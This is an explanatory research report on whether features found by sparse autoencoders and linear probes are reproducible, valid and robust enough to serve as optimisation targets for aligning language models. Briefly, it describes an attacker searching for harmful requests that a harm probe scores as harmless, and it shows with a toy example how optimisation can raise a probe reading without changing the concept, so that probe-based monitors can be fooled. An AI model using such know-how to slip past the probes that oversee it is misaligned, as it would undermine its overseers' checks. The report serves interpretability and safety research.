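# Can features found by sparse autoencoders and probes serve as stable targets for optimisation?

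## What it means to optimise towards a feature inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text in short pieces (tokens) and predicts what comes next. It makes each prediction through a long series of calculations, layer by layer, that are learned in training rather than designed by people. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what these calculations represent. They have built tools that pick out patterns inside a network that seem to represent concepts such as "harmful request", "true statement" or "deception". Several proposals would train a model, or steer it while it runs, so that the quantity such a tool measures goes up or down. Whether the measurements are reliable enough for this use depends a good deal on what exactly the tools measure.

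### Activations, directions and probes

For every token, each layer of the network computes a vector, usually of some thousands of numbers, called the activation. It can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and much of interpretability relies on the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks this "linear representation hypothesis" into two claims, that a network represents several concepts together by adding their vectors and that the length of a concept's vector reflects the concept's intensity. The paper reports that the strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are represented this way, is false for some models. There is a fair amount of evidence for the weak version, that some concepts are.

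The simplest way to find a concept direction is to run the model on examples with the property and examples without it, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Each group is a cluster, a set of activations that lie close together and that the researcher treats as one concept. The direction runs from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other.

A probe is a small classifier that does the same job with more care. In its linear form it computes

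z = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it measures how far h extends along w. The number z is the probe's reading. Training starts from labelled examples and adjusts w and b until positive examples get high readings and negative ones low readings. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, the difference of averages depends only on the two centres, while a probe of this type (a logistic regression) uses every training example and looks for the direction that classifies best. The two directions need not coincide, although both may carry the same label.

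A harmless example comes from Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who tested in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* whether language models represent grammaticality separately from sentence probability. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few tokens. Then they trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The labels were imperfect, since a check of 5,000 pairs found that only about 94% of the damaged sentences were ungrammatical. The probe still worked on sentences that linguists had written and judged, and even on other languages. On the model Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on English reached an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish, against 0.66 for the model's own sentence probabilities. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores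 above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility, the probe did worse than the probabilities, which is desirable in a measure of grammar.

A probe's success is good evidence that the information is present in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model uses it. Probes find correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, and can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

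### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what somebody thought to label. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get a list of features without labels. Its motive is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so long as only a few of them are active at any time. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rebuilds each activation from a few items in a large dictionary:

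ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, c is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction in activation space (the "decoder direction"), and zᵢ is a number, zero or positive, for how much of that direction to add. Training makes two demands at once. The reconstruction should be accurate, so the squared distance between h and ĥ should be small; and few of the zᵢ should differ from zero. In the basic version the training loss is

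‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Later versions count the active items directly, or simply keep the largest few. To give an idea of scale, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the small model Qwen3-1.7B with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 items, aiming for 80 or 160 active ones per token.

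Each item of the dictionary is called a latent. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public release of SAEs, adopted this word to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features that the language model is supposed to contain. The distinction matters here because the answer to this report's question depends partly on whether the two match. A latent also has a reading, zᵢ. In the plain design that *Towards Universality* (2024) uses, the SAE computes zᵢ as eᵢ·h + bᵢ and sets any negative result to zero. Apart from that minimum of zero, this is a linear probe learned without labels. The direction eᵢ that detects the latent can differ from the direction dᵢ that the latent adds to the reconstruction.

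A person or another language model typically labels each latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. Sometimes one concept spreads over several latents, because a larger dictionary tends to split a broad latent into narrower ones. Anyone who wants the broad concept back must then group those latents and treat their activations together. The dictionary also misses some of the information in the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

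### Four places where a reading becomes a target

A reading becomes a target once some process optimises to raise or lower it. This can happen in four places, which differ in what the process can change.

In input search, an algorithm varies the text to find an input with an extreme probe reading, while the model and probe stay fixed. Interpretability researchers do this to learn what a component responds to. An attacker might do it to find a harmful request that a harm probe scores as harmless.

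Steering changes the activation directly. While the model runs, someone adds a multiple s of a direction v, so that h becomes h + sv, and the probe's reading becomes

w·(h + sv) + b = z + s(w·v)

Steering therefore changes the reading at that layer by a known amount whatever the model does next, so a higher reading afterwards is not evidence that the concept changed too. Checking that requires looking at the output, as He et al. did for refusal. They fed the model one request for help with hacking and one refusal, picked latents that were often and strongly active on the words of the refusal, and found that steering with such latents could make the models refuse. Their test was loose because it counted any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if the answer then complied with the request.

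Training through the activations changes the model's weights. The training loss includes the probe's reading, z, of the model's own activations, h. Backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how each weight affects the loss, runs back through the probe into the model. By the chain rule, the gradient of z with respect to the weights is the probe's direction, w, times the rate at which h changes with those weights. The formula has no term for the concept itself, so training favours whatever change moves h along w. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is a recent example that uses probe readings as the only alignment signal and compares a frozen probe with one refitted repeatedly as the model changes.

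In the fourth arrangement, one model writes a text, a fixed model processes it, and a probe on the fixed model supplies the reward. The probe does not read the writer's own activations, so the writer can raise the reward only by writing something different. The probe gives a reading for each token, and these must be combined into a single reward. The simplest method among the baselines in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is to average the readings over all the tokens.

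### "Just Retarget the Search"

Developers might want to optimise towards a feature because ordinary training scores a model on its outputs, and a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. If a developer could measure the reasons, training could act on them. *Intentional design*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, likens shaping training in this way to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

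The idea has its purest form in a proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. People who design alignment schemes, he complained, tend to describe something complicated and then add that good interpretability tools would make it work better. If the tools were that good, one could drop the scheme and use the tools:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of whatever goal we want it to have.
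2. Find the internal process by which the AI searches for plans.
3. Rewire the search process so that it aims at the concept.

He called this "Just Retarget the Search", and it needs two assumptions. The first is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which claims that a wide variety of minds trained on the same world converge on much the same concepts, so the AI will have its own concept of, for example, human values or what its user intends. The case for it starts from physics. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes a box of gas in which collisions soon wipe out all usable information except the energy, the volume and the number of molecules, so any observer, human or otherwise, will describe the gas with those quantities. The second assumption, from the literature on learned optimisation, is that training will produce a general-purpose search process inside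 the AI that takes a goal as its input and could take a different one.

If both assumptions hold, retargeting would be very useful. Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting the system to pursue the goal it was given. Retargeting would eliminate the inner problem because the developer would write the goal in directly.

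Wentworth expected the first step to be more like composing a description in the AI's internal language than looking up one concept. He also expected some goals, such as "user intention", to be easier to express in that language than others, such as "human values". Developers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training to keep it from settling on something else while it was still half-formed. Outer alignment would remain unsolved. He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. If one of the method's assumptions failed, he thought many rival schemes would suffer too, or the system might turn out to be less dangerous.

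Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, disputed that last point in a reply to the post. He argued that other schemes still get some benefit from poor tools. In debate, where two AIs argue before a judge, a debater who can show only that certain neurons are active could still point out that its opponent is thinking about synthesising pathogens. Retargeting cannot use a tool that weak. This seems right, and it applies well beyond Wentworth's proposal. A rough reading may be valuable as one piece of evidence among several, even if it is too rough to serve as an optimisation target.

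Shah also doubted that there would be a search process to retarget. He argued that a system limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it must rely mostly on rules of thumb to decide which plans to consider, and those rules may be specific to the old goal. Wentworth answered that many rules of thumb depend only on the environment. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide between any two points. Shah eventually allowed that retargeting might work on the architecture Wentworth had in mind, but he still expected real systems to be more specialised. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose tables of solved endgames would become worthless if its goal changed from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible.

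*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) argues that finding the target concept may be enough, even without finding the search process, since a developer could then fine-tune the AI towards that concept instead of a shallow correlate. This approach, which is close to the one tried in the experiments with probes, depends entirely on the concept.

A pointer to a concept inside a model may not keep its meaning. A model learns a concept only as finely as its training requires. It may later split that concept into several, and the pointer doesn't determine which one to follow. For example, once physicists separated mass from weight, an instruction to keep an object's heaviness constant had two interpretations, which agree on the ground but differ in orbit. Wentworth concedes in his post that a target may lose its meaning after such a shift. A commenter on his 2025 update goes further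 and doubts that the concepts we most care about are natural ones for an AI at all, since "love" or "humour" may depend on having a human sort of mind.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth objects that researchers treat neurons, or directions in activation space, as the natural units of representation because they are easy to measure, when the natural units have to be discovered. At the end of 2025, retargeting was still his median plan, and he described how networks represent the structure of the world as a wide-open question. So his argument for aiming at internal concepts, which is the best known, gives little support to aiming at the latents and probe directions now available.

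### Four requirements on a target

Whether a reading can serve as a target for optimisation depends on four properties. The first is reproducibility, which means that training the tool again on the same model should find the same feature. Otherwise the target is partly an accident of one training run. The second is validity, which means that the reading tracks the concept on inputs unlike those used to find it. A harm probe that actually detects rude words is not valid. The third is persistence, which means that the reading keeps its meaning when developers retrain or replace the model. Someone who steers one fixed model can do without persistence, but someone who trains a model against a frozen probe needs it because the model changes at every step. The fourth is robustness under optimisation, which means that the reading still tracks the concept after an optimiser has targeted it. Measures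 often fail to do this (Goodhart's law).

It may seem that a reading which passes the first three tests should pass the fourth. A small invented example shows otherwise. Take a grammaticality probe on a model whose activations have just two components, h₁ and h₂. On every sentence that people write, in any language, the two agree: both are near 2 if the sentence is grammatical and near 0 if it is not. Probe training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which divides the weight equally between components that carry the same information, so the probe comes out as something like

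z = h₁ + h₂ − 2

with a reading of 2 for good sentences and −2 for broken ones. Training it again on the same data gives the same answer, because this training problem has only one solution. It works on new sentences and new languages, since the components agree there too. Let us suppose that it also survives an ordinary update of the model. Now suppose that only h₁ affects what the model writes, and set an optimiser to raise z. It can start from the activation of a broken sentence, (0, 0), leave h₁ alone and push h₂ up to 6. The reading is now 4, double that of any grammatical sentence, and the model's grammar is exactly as bad as before.

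Real activations have many more spare components than this for an optimiser to use. When Wang and colleagues fitted their probe to small random subsets of a model's neurons, it still detected grammaticality, which suggests that the network carries the signal in many places at once.

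## Whether a sparse autoencoder finds the same features twice

The grammaticality probe in the example above comes out the same every time because its training problem has only one solution. An SAE is not guaranteed to do so. Its weights start from random numbers, determined by a "seed", and training improves them in small steps. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the SAE loss has many local optima, so two runs on identical data can produce different dictionaries.

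### Matching the latents of two runs

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. One could shuffle the whole dictionary without changing a single reconstruction, so latent 500 in one run has no special relation to latent 500 in another. Any comparison must therefore begin by pairing them up. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions,

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ·dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

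which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but then several latents may end up with the same partner. Paulo and Belrose use a one-to-one assignment instead. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the pairing with the highest average cosine in which no latent appears twice. The choice between these two rules makes little difference in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, paired nearest neighbours and got almost the same matches when they switched to one-to-one assignment.

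Two matched latents then count as the same if their cosine similarity reaches a cut-off, usually 0.7. Paulo and Belrose match latents twice, once by decoder direction and once by the encoder direction that detects each latent. They call a latent shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a similar double test but takes the absolute value of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a perfect match. That may be acceptable for counting features, but not for pushing activations along one of them.

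Another measure, activation similarity, compares when two latents are active on the same text. It is the mean of zᵢzⱼ divided by the square root of (mean zᵢ² × mean zⱼ²), where zᵢ and zⱼ are the latents' values, one from each SAE. It equals 1 if the two values stay in proportion and 0 if the latents are never active together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even in SAEs that reconstruct the model's activations perfectly.

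Two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse. For the first case, suppose that all activations lie along one direction g and differ only in length. One latent can cover lengths up to 2 and another all greater lengths, both with decoder direction g. Their decoder cosine is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. For the second, suppose that every activation is a multiple of g₁ + g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are at right angles. A latent that adds g₁ and a latent that adds g₂ will always be active together and in proportion, so their activation similarity is 1, while their decoder cosine is 0.

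Trained SAEs, too, can overlap much more by activation than by decoder direction. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs of 64 latents each on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. At a similarity cut-off of 0.7, pairs of runs shared 1.1% of their latents when compared by decoder direction, but 29% when compared by activation on stories about families and 31% on stories about animals. These SAEs are very small, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

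The relevant comparison depends on how the latent will be used. Steering adds the decoder direction, so the decoder cosine is relevant, but a high cosine doesn't guarantee the same effect on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that two nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if the later layers ignore the component they share. A reward computed from a latent's reading depends on when the latent is active and how strongly. Training through the activations follows the gradient of the reading. For an active latent in the plain design, that gradient is the encoder direction, which several of the studies below never compare.

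Their own method replaces the verdict of "same" or "different" with a transport plan, a tool from mathematics for moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. It works as follows:

1. Give each latent a weight, namely its mean squared reading over some body of text, as a share of the total for its SAE.
2. Give each pair of latents, one from each SAE, a cost of 2 × (1 − activation similarity). The cost is 0 for readings that stay in proportion and 2 for latents that are never active together.
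3. Find the cheapest way to move the weights of the first SAE onto those of the second. A latent may send parts of its weight to several partners, but it must send exactly what it has, and each partner must receive exactly its own weight. A small extra term spreads the flow a little and makes the solution unique.
4. Read off the results. The total cost measures how far apart the two dictionaries are, and the flows show which latents correspond and to what degree.

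In one TinyStories run, a latent was most active on "mom", "my" and "dad". On stories about families, almost 99% of its weight went to a latent in another run with similar top words, but this was only 55% of the weight the second latent received. The second latent covers the first but also receives weight from elsewhere, which a yes-or-no match would not show. These flows of weight depend on the text and the similarity measure, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that they don't establish that two latents mean the same thing.

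### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs of about 32,000 latents each on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. By the double test, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, they shared only 30%. The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero.

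Paulo and Belrose call the unmatched latents orphans, and some of them represent meaningful features. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in the citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label accurately predicted where the latent would be active, but the latent's alignment with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some features that a person could easily understand.

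Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents recurred, and the design of the SAE explains at least part of the difference. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, the basic version described above. The newer TopK SAEs keep only the k largest readings for each token. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between TopK runs than between ReLU runs, even at the same sparsity. Larger dictionaries and larger k also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

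*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the same trend with size. For its Gemini SAEs, the share of latents with a match in a second run fell from 92% with 512 latents to 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768, though the largest SAE also had twice as many active latents per token. The trend varied by layer in Pythia-160M. When Gerasimov and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents, the share that recurred in nearly every run rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 but fell from 51% to 32% at layer 7.

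Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. Agreement among those SAEs is therefore weak evidence that runs with different seeds would agree.

### Stable and unstable latents

An overall percentage is of limited use to someone who wants to know about one particular latent. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated a separate figure for each. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, chose one run as the anchor, and counted for each of its latents how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

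p̂ᵢ = (number of runs with a match for latent i) / 95

The average was about 0.75. The paper calls a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and about 10% were unstable. Extending the training to 10 billion tokens lowered the unstable share only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

To find out what stable and unstable latents contribute, the researchers deleted some of each from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. Even so, deleting unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while deleting stable ones did much more damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic labels for unstable latents and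 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "wr", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar phrases.

This is fairly good news for anyone looking for targets, since few people would want to optimise towards words that begin with "wr". However, the concepts that matter most for safety may well be rare in ordinary text. A developer might need a latent for requests about nerve agents, for example, even if it contributes almost nothing to predictions on ordinary web text. Rare latents recur less reliably. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, matched latents across TopK runs on Pythia-160M and sorted the pairs by how often they were active. Pairs active on fewer than about 2 tokens per million had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those active on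 more than about 27,000 per million.

A convincing label is also no substitute for checking whether a latent recurs across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of stable latents collapsed, but many of the automatic labels still scored well.

### One plane, two sets of axes

When a latent fails to recur, the information it carried may still be there. A small example shows how. Suppose that part of a model's activation varies within a plane, evenly in all directions. Readings cannot be negative, so an SAE needs four latents to cover the plane. In run A they point east, north, west and south. In run B they point north-east, north-west, south-west and south-east, so the axes are 45 degrees apart. Now take the activation 3 units east and 1 unit north:

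- Run A: 3 × east + 1 × north
- Run B: 2.83 × north-east + 1.41 × south-east

Both reconstructions are exact, and each uses two active latents. Averaged over the whole plane, the two dictionaries have the same loss, so which one a run learns depends on the seed. Yet the highest cosine between any latent of run A and any latent of run B is cos 45° ≈ 0.707. With a cut-off of 0.71, all eight latents would count as unique to their runs, although both runs represent the same plane.

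These pairs would barely pass the usual cut-off of 0.7. In three dimensions, one can rotate a set of axes so that no new axis has a cosine above 2/3 with any old one, so no pair would pass. In n dimensions, the highest cosine can be as low as 1/√n for some values of n, such as 4 or 16.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether SAEs behave this way, using artificial data with known features. They placed 80 features in general position in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane within it. The SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the latents representing them together spanned much the same plane from run to run.

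In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also approximated the unstable latents of other runs well. This supports the idea that the seed often affects only how an SAE divides up a shared region, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent. They measured the region's effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which the directions spread, at 59 to 65% of the full 768 dimensions. That is about 450 to 500, compared with two in the artificial example. A region that large is not a single concept, and nobody has yet shown how to divide it into small subspaces that each correspond to one.

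### Training for consistency, and what it costs

Song and colleagues think the pessimism about seeds is premature, and argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and train for it. They adapt a theorem from sparse coding to show that the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its latents, if exactly k latents are active each time, the reconstruction is perfect, the data are varied enough, and no two different sets of k readings produce the same activation. The last condition is demanding because it requires any 2k directions in the dictionary to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. For k of 2 or more, three directions in one plane violate this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to the crowded planes of the previous example.

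In their experiments on artificial data, the results depended heavily on the size of the dictionary. When it matched the number of true features, TopK SAEs recovered them with an average cosine of 0.97. When it had 160 latents for 80 true features, each run still matched the true features well (0.95), but the runs agreed less with one another (0.77). This happened because several latents could match one feature about equally well, so disagreement between runs doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

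On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.80 between TopK runs after one-to-one matching. This average is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is a share above a cut-off. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings for each type of SAE to maximise the average. TopK scored higher than the standard ReLU design in their tests, but both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite. This may be partly because many latents in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs were hardly ever active, which lowers the average. The studies also used different layers and training settings, so it remains unclear which design is more consistent between runs.

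Gerasimov and colleagues compare consistency and accuracy for SAEs on GPT-2 with about 60 active latents per token. Explained variance measures reconstruction accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
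| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. In this comparison, each gain in stability comes with some loss of accuracy. The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable latents, but it leaves about 17% of the variance unexplained, against 11% for TopK. A concept in the unexplained part cannot become a target.

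Archetypal SAEs attack the problem through geometry. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found an average cosine of only about 0.5 between TopK runs on the vision model DINOv2. In their design, each dictionary direction must be a weighted average of real activations,

dᵢ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. This confines the dictionary to the region that the data occupy (their convex hull), so the seed has less room to matter. The price is flexibility. A relaxed version allows small departures from that region, and Fel and colleagues report that it rebuilds the activations of vision models as well as standard SAEs do. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive reconstructions, so for language models the cost may be much higher.

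*Aligned Training* (2026) uses a lighter constraint, fixing the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions, eᵢ·dᵢ, at 1. With 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the paper reports closer agreement between seeds throughout training. The constraint also helps with steering, because adding s units of an active latent's decoder direction raises that latent's reading by exactly s.

Another way to handle the differences between runs is to combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It had far fewer unstable latents and almost the original accuracy. It scored slightly better than a standard SAE on two common benchmarks and slightly worse on two others. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs instead of one. The final training also made some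 of the selected latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

### What can serve as a target

A latent that recurs in nearly every run is reproducible, and a developer can check for this by training a handful of SAEs with different seeds. But the usual cut-off for matching latents, a cosine of 0.7, is too loose for choosing optimisation targets. At that cosine, a step of length 1 along one latent's direction moves the activation 0.7 along its partner's direction and 0.71 at right angles to it. Two such latents may deserve the same label, but optimising hard for one will produce quite different activations from optimising hard for the other. At a cosine of 0.96, the part at right angles shrinks to 0.28. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents falls for every type of SAE as the cut-off rises, so the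 share that would make good targets is smaller than the 52% in their main experiment.

If only a subspace recurs across runs, it can still serve as a coarser target. In the example of the plane, the activation's component within the plane has length √10 in both runs, since 3² + 1² and 2.83² + 1.41² both come to 10. A developer could penalise that length, or delete the component, whichever axes the SAE had found. But the length doesn't distinguish north from south. If "honest" lies to the north and "dishonest" to the south, the developer needs labelled examples to find out which way to push.

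A latent from a single run that hasn't been checked against other seeds should not be a target, though it may still be useful for exploration. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several possible ones. That standard is reasonable for describing a model, but optimisation needs a stricter one because it acts on one particular direction, and an equally valid decomposition might have supplied another.

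Checking for recurrence also cannot detect an error that occurs in every run. The 96 SAEs on GPT-2 were trained on the same data, in the same order, with the same loss. If that loss favours absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on inputs that a narrower latent covers, the same gap may appear in all 96.

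## Whether a latent matches the concept in its label

A latent can recur in every run and still not represent the concept in its label. A language model usually writes the label after seeing only some of the texts that activate the latent.

### How a latent gets its label

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the procedure:

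1. Collect up to 15 of the text sequences on which the latent is most active.
2. Ask a language model (GPT-4o-mini) for a short description of what they have in common, such as "sentiment terms".
3. Take 50 sequences on which the latent is active, at varying strengths, and 50 random ones on which it is not. Ask a second copy of the language model to tell them apart using only the description.

The label's score is the share of correct answers. A high score shows that the description fits the texts on which the latent is active, but it reveals little about whether the latent misses other texts that fit the description. Suppose one sequence in 1,000 contains an insult, and a latent labelled "insult" misses a fifth of those sequences. A test with 50 random inactive sequences will then include a missed insult only about one time in 100. Even if the latent missed nine insults in ten, the test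 would include one only about one time in 20.

These two properties are usually called precision, the share of a latent's activations that involve the concept, and recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *A is for Absorption* that most work on SAEs looks at the most strongly activating examples, and that the more rigorous studies often measure only precision. Someone who wants to train a concept out of a model needs to measure recall too.

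A label also describes when a latent is active, which may differ from what the latent does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tried to read the effect from the model's weights by calculating which output tokens each decoder direction makes more likely. In Gemma-2-9B, only about a quarter of latents made a coherent set of tokens more likely, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Removing one of these latents changed the score of its top token far more than removing a comparable latent without a coherent set. The other latents may have other useful effects, but a description of their inputs doesn't reveal them.

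In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output scores. The changes rarely lay along one direction. Latents for facts, such as the country a city is in, had fairly structured effects, though usually in several directions. Latents involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt had scattered effects, which makes sense because the copied content changes each time. A latent can therefore have a clear label and affect the output without having one consistent effect that a developer could turn up or down.

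### Splitting, absorption and mixing

Even if the label describes the inputs well, the latent may cover only part of the concept. The mildest form of this is splitting, where a concept is divided among several latents. In one SAE on the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that begin with a capital "L" and another for those that begin with a small "l". They detect splits by training a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent improves the probe markedly, the concept is probably split among the latents used. Splitting need not cause much trouble, since both halves are easy to find.

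Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues tested for it with first letters because the right answer is always clear. They prompted the model to name the first letter of a word, trained a linear probe for each letter on the word's activation, and looked for the SAE latent closest to each probe. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. Another latent, which responds to "short" and its variants, was active instead.

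The "short" latent carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active on this word, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing it damaged the model's ability to name the letter more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers first deleted its component along the probe direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

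The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then s + t. An SAE could rebuild it in two ways:

- Two latents, s and t, each with a reading of 1. The readings add up to 2.
- One latent pointing along s + t, scaled to length 1, with a reading of √2. The readings add up to about 1.41.

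Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty and uses one latent instead of two. Training therefore favours an "S" latent that stays inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with a more general one. They also reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present.

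Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. Changing the sparsity doesn't solve the problem. Latents in the sparser SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, those in the less sparse SAEs tended to have low precision and high recall, and none matched the ordinary probe.

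In a small dictionary, features that tend to occur together can end up in one latent. Korznikov and colleagues list this among the known faults of SAEs under the name "feature hedging". Suppose that a model represents insults along a direction f₁ and shouting along an orthogonal direction f₂, that half of all insults are shouted, and that nobody shouts otherwise. Suppose also that the dictionary has room for only one latent to represent both. If the latent points along f₁, it reconstructs the insult but misses the shouting, with an average squared error of 0.5 per insult. The direction with the smallest error, about 0.85f₁ + 0.53f₂, reduces this to 0.19. The latent's most active examples would then all be shouted insults, so "insult" would seem a fair label, but a developer who trained the model to lower the latent's activation would partly be training it to shout less.

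### No dictionary size gives the right units

Small dictionaries mix features and large ones split and absorb them, and there may be no size in between that gets them right. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found no sign that SAEs of any size provide a canonical set of latents, which they define as one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no latent divides further).

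To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the latent had duplicated information already there. On GPT-2, an SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close match in an SAE with 768. One of these responded to "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Each larger SAE they tested this way added some new latents, so the smaller ones had missed some information entirely.

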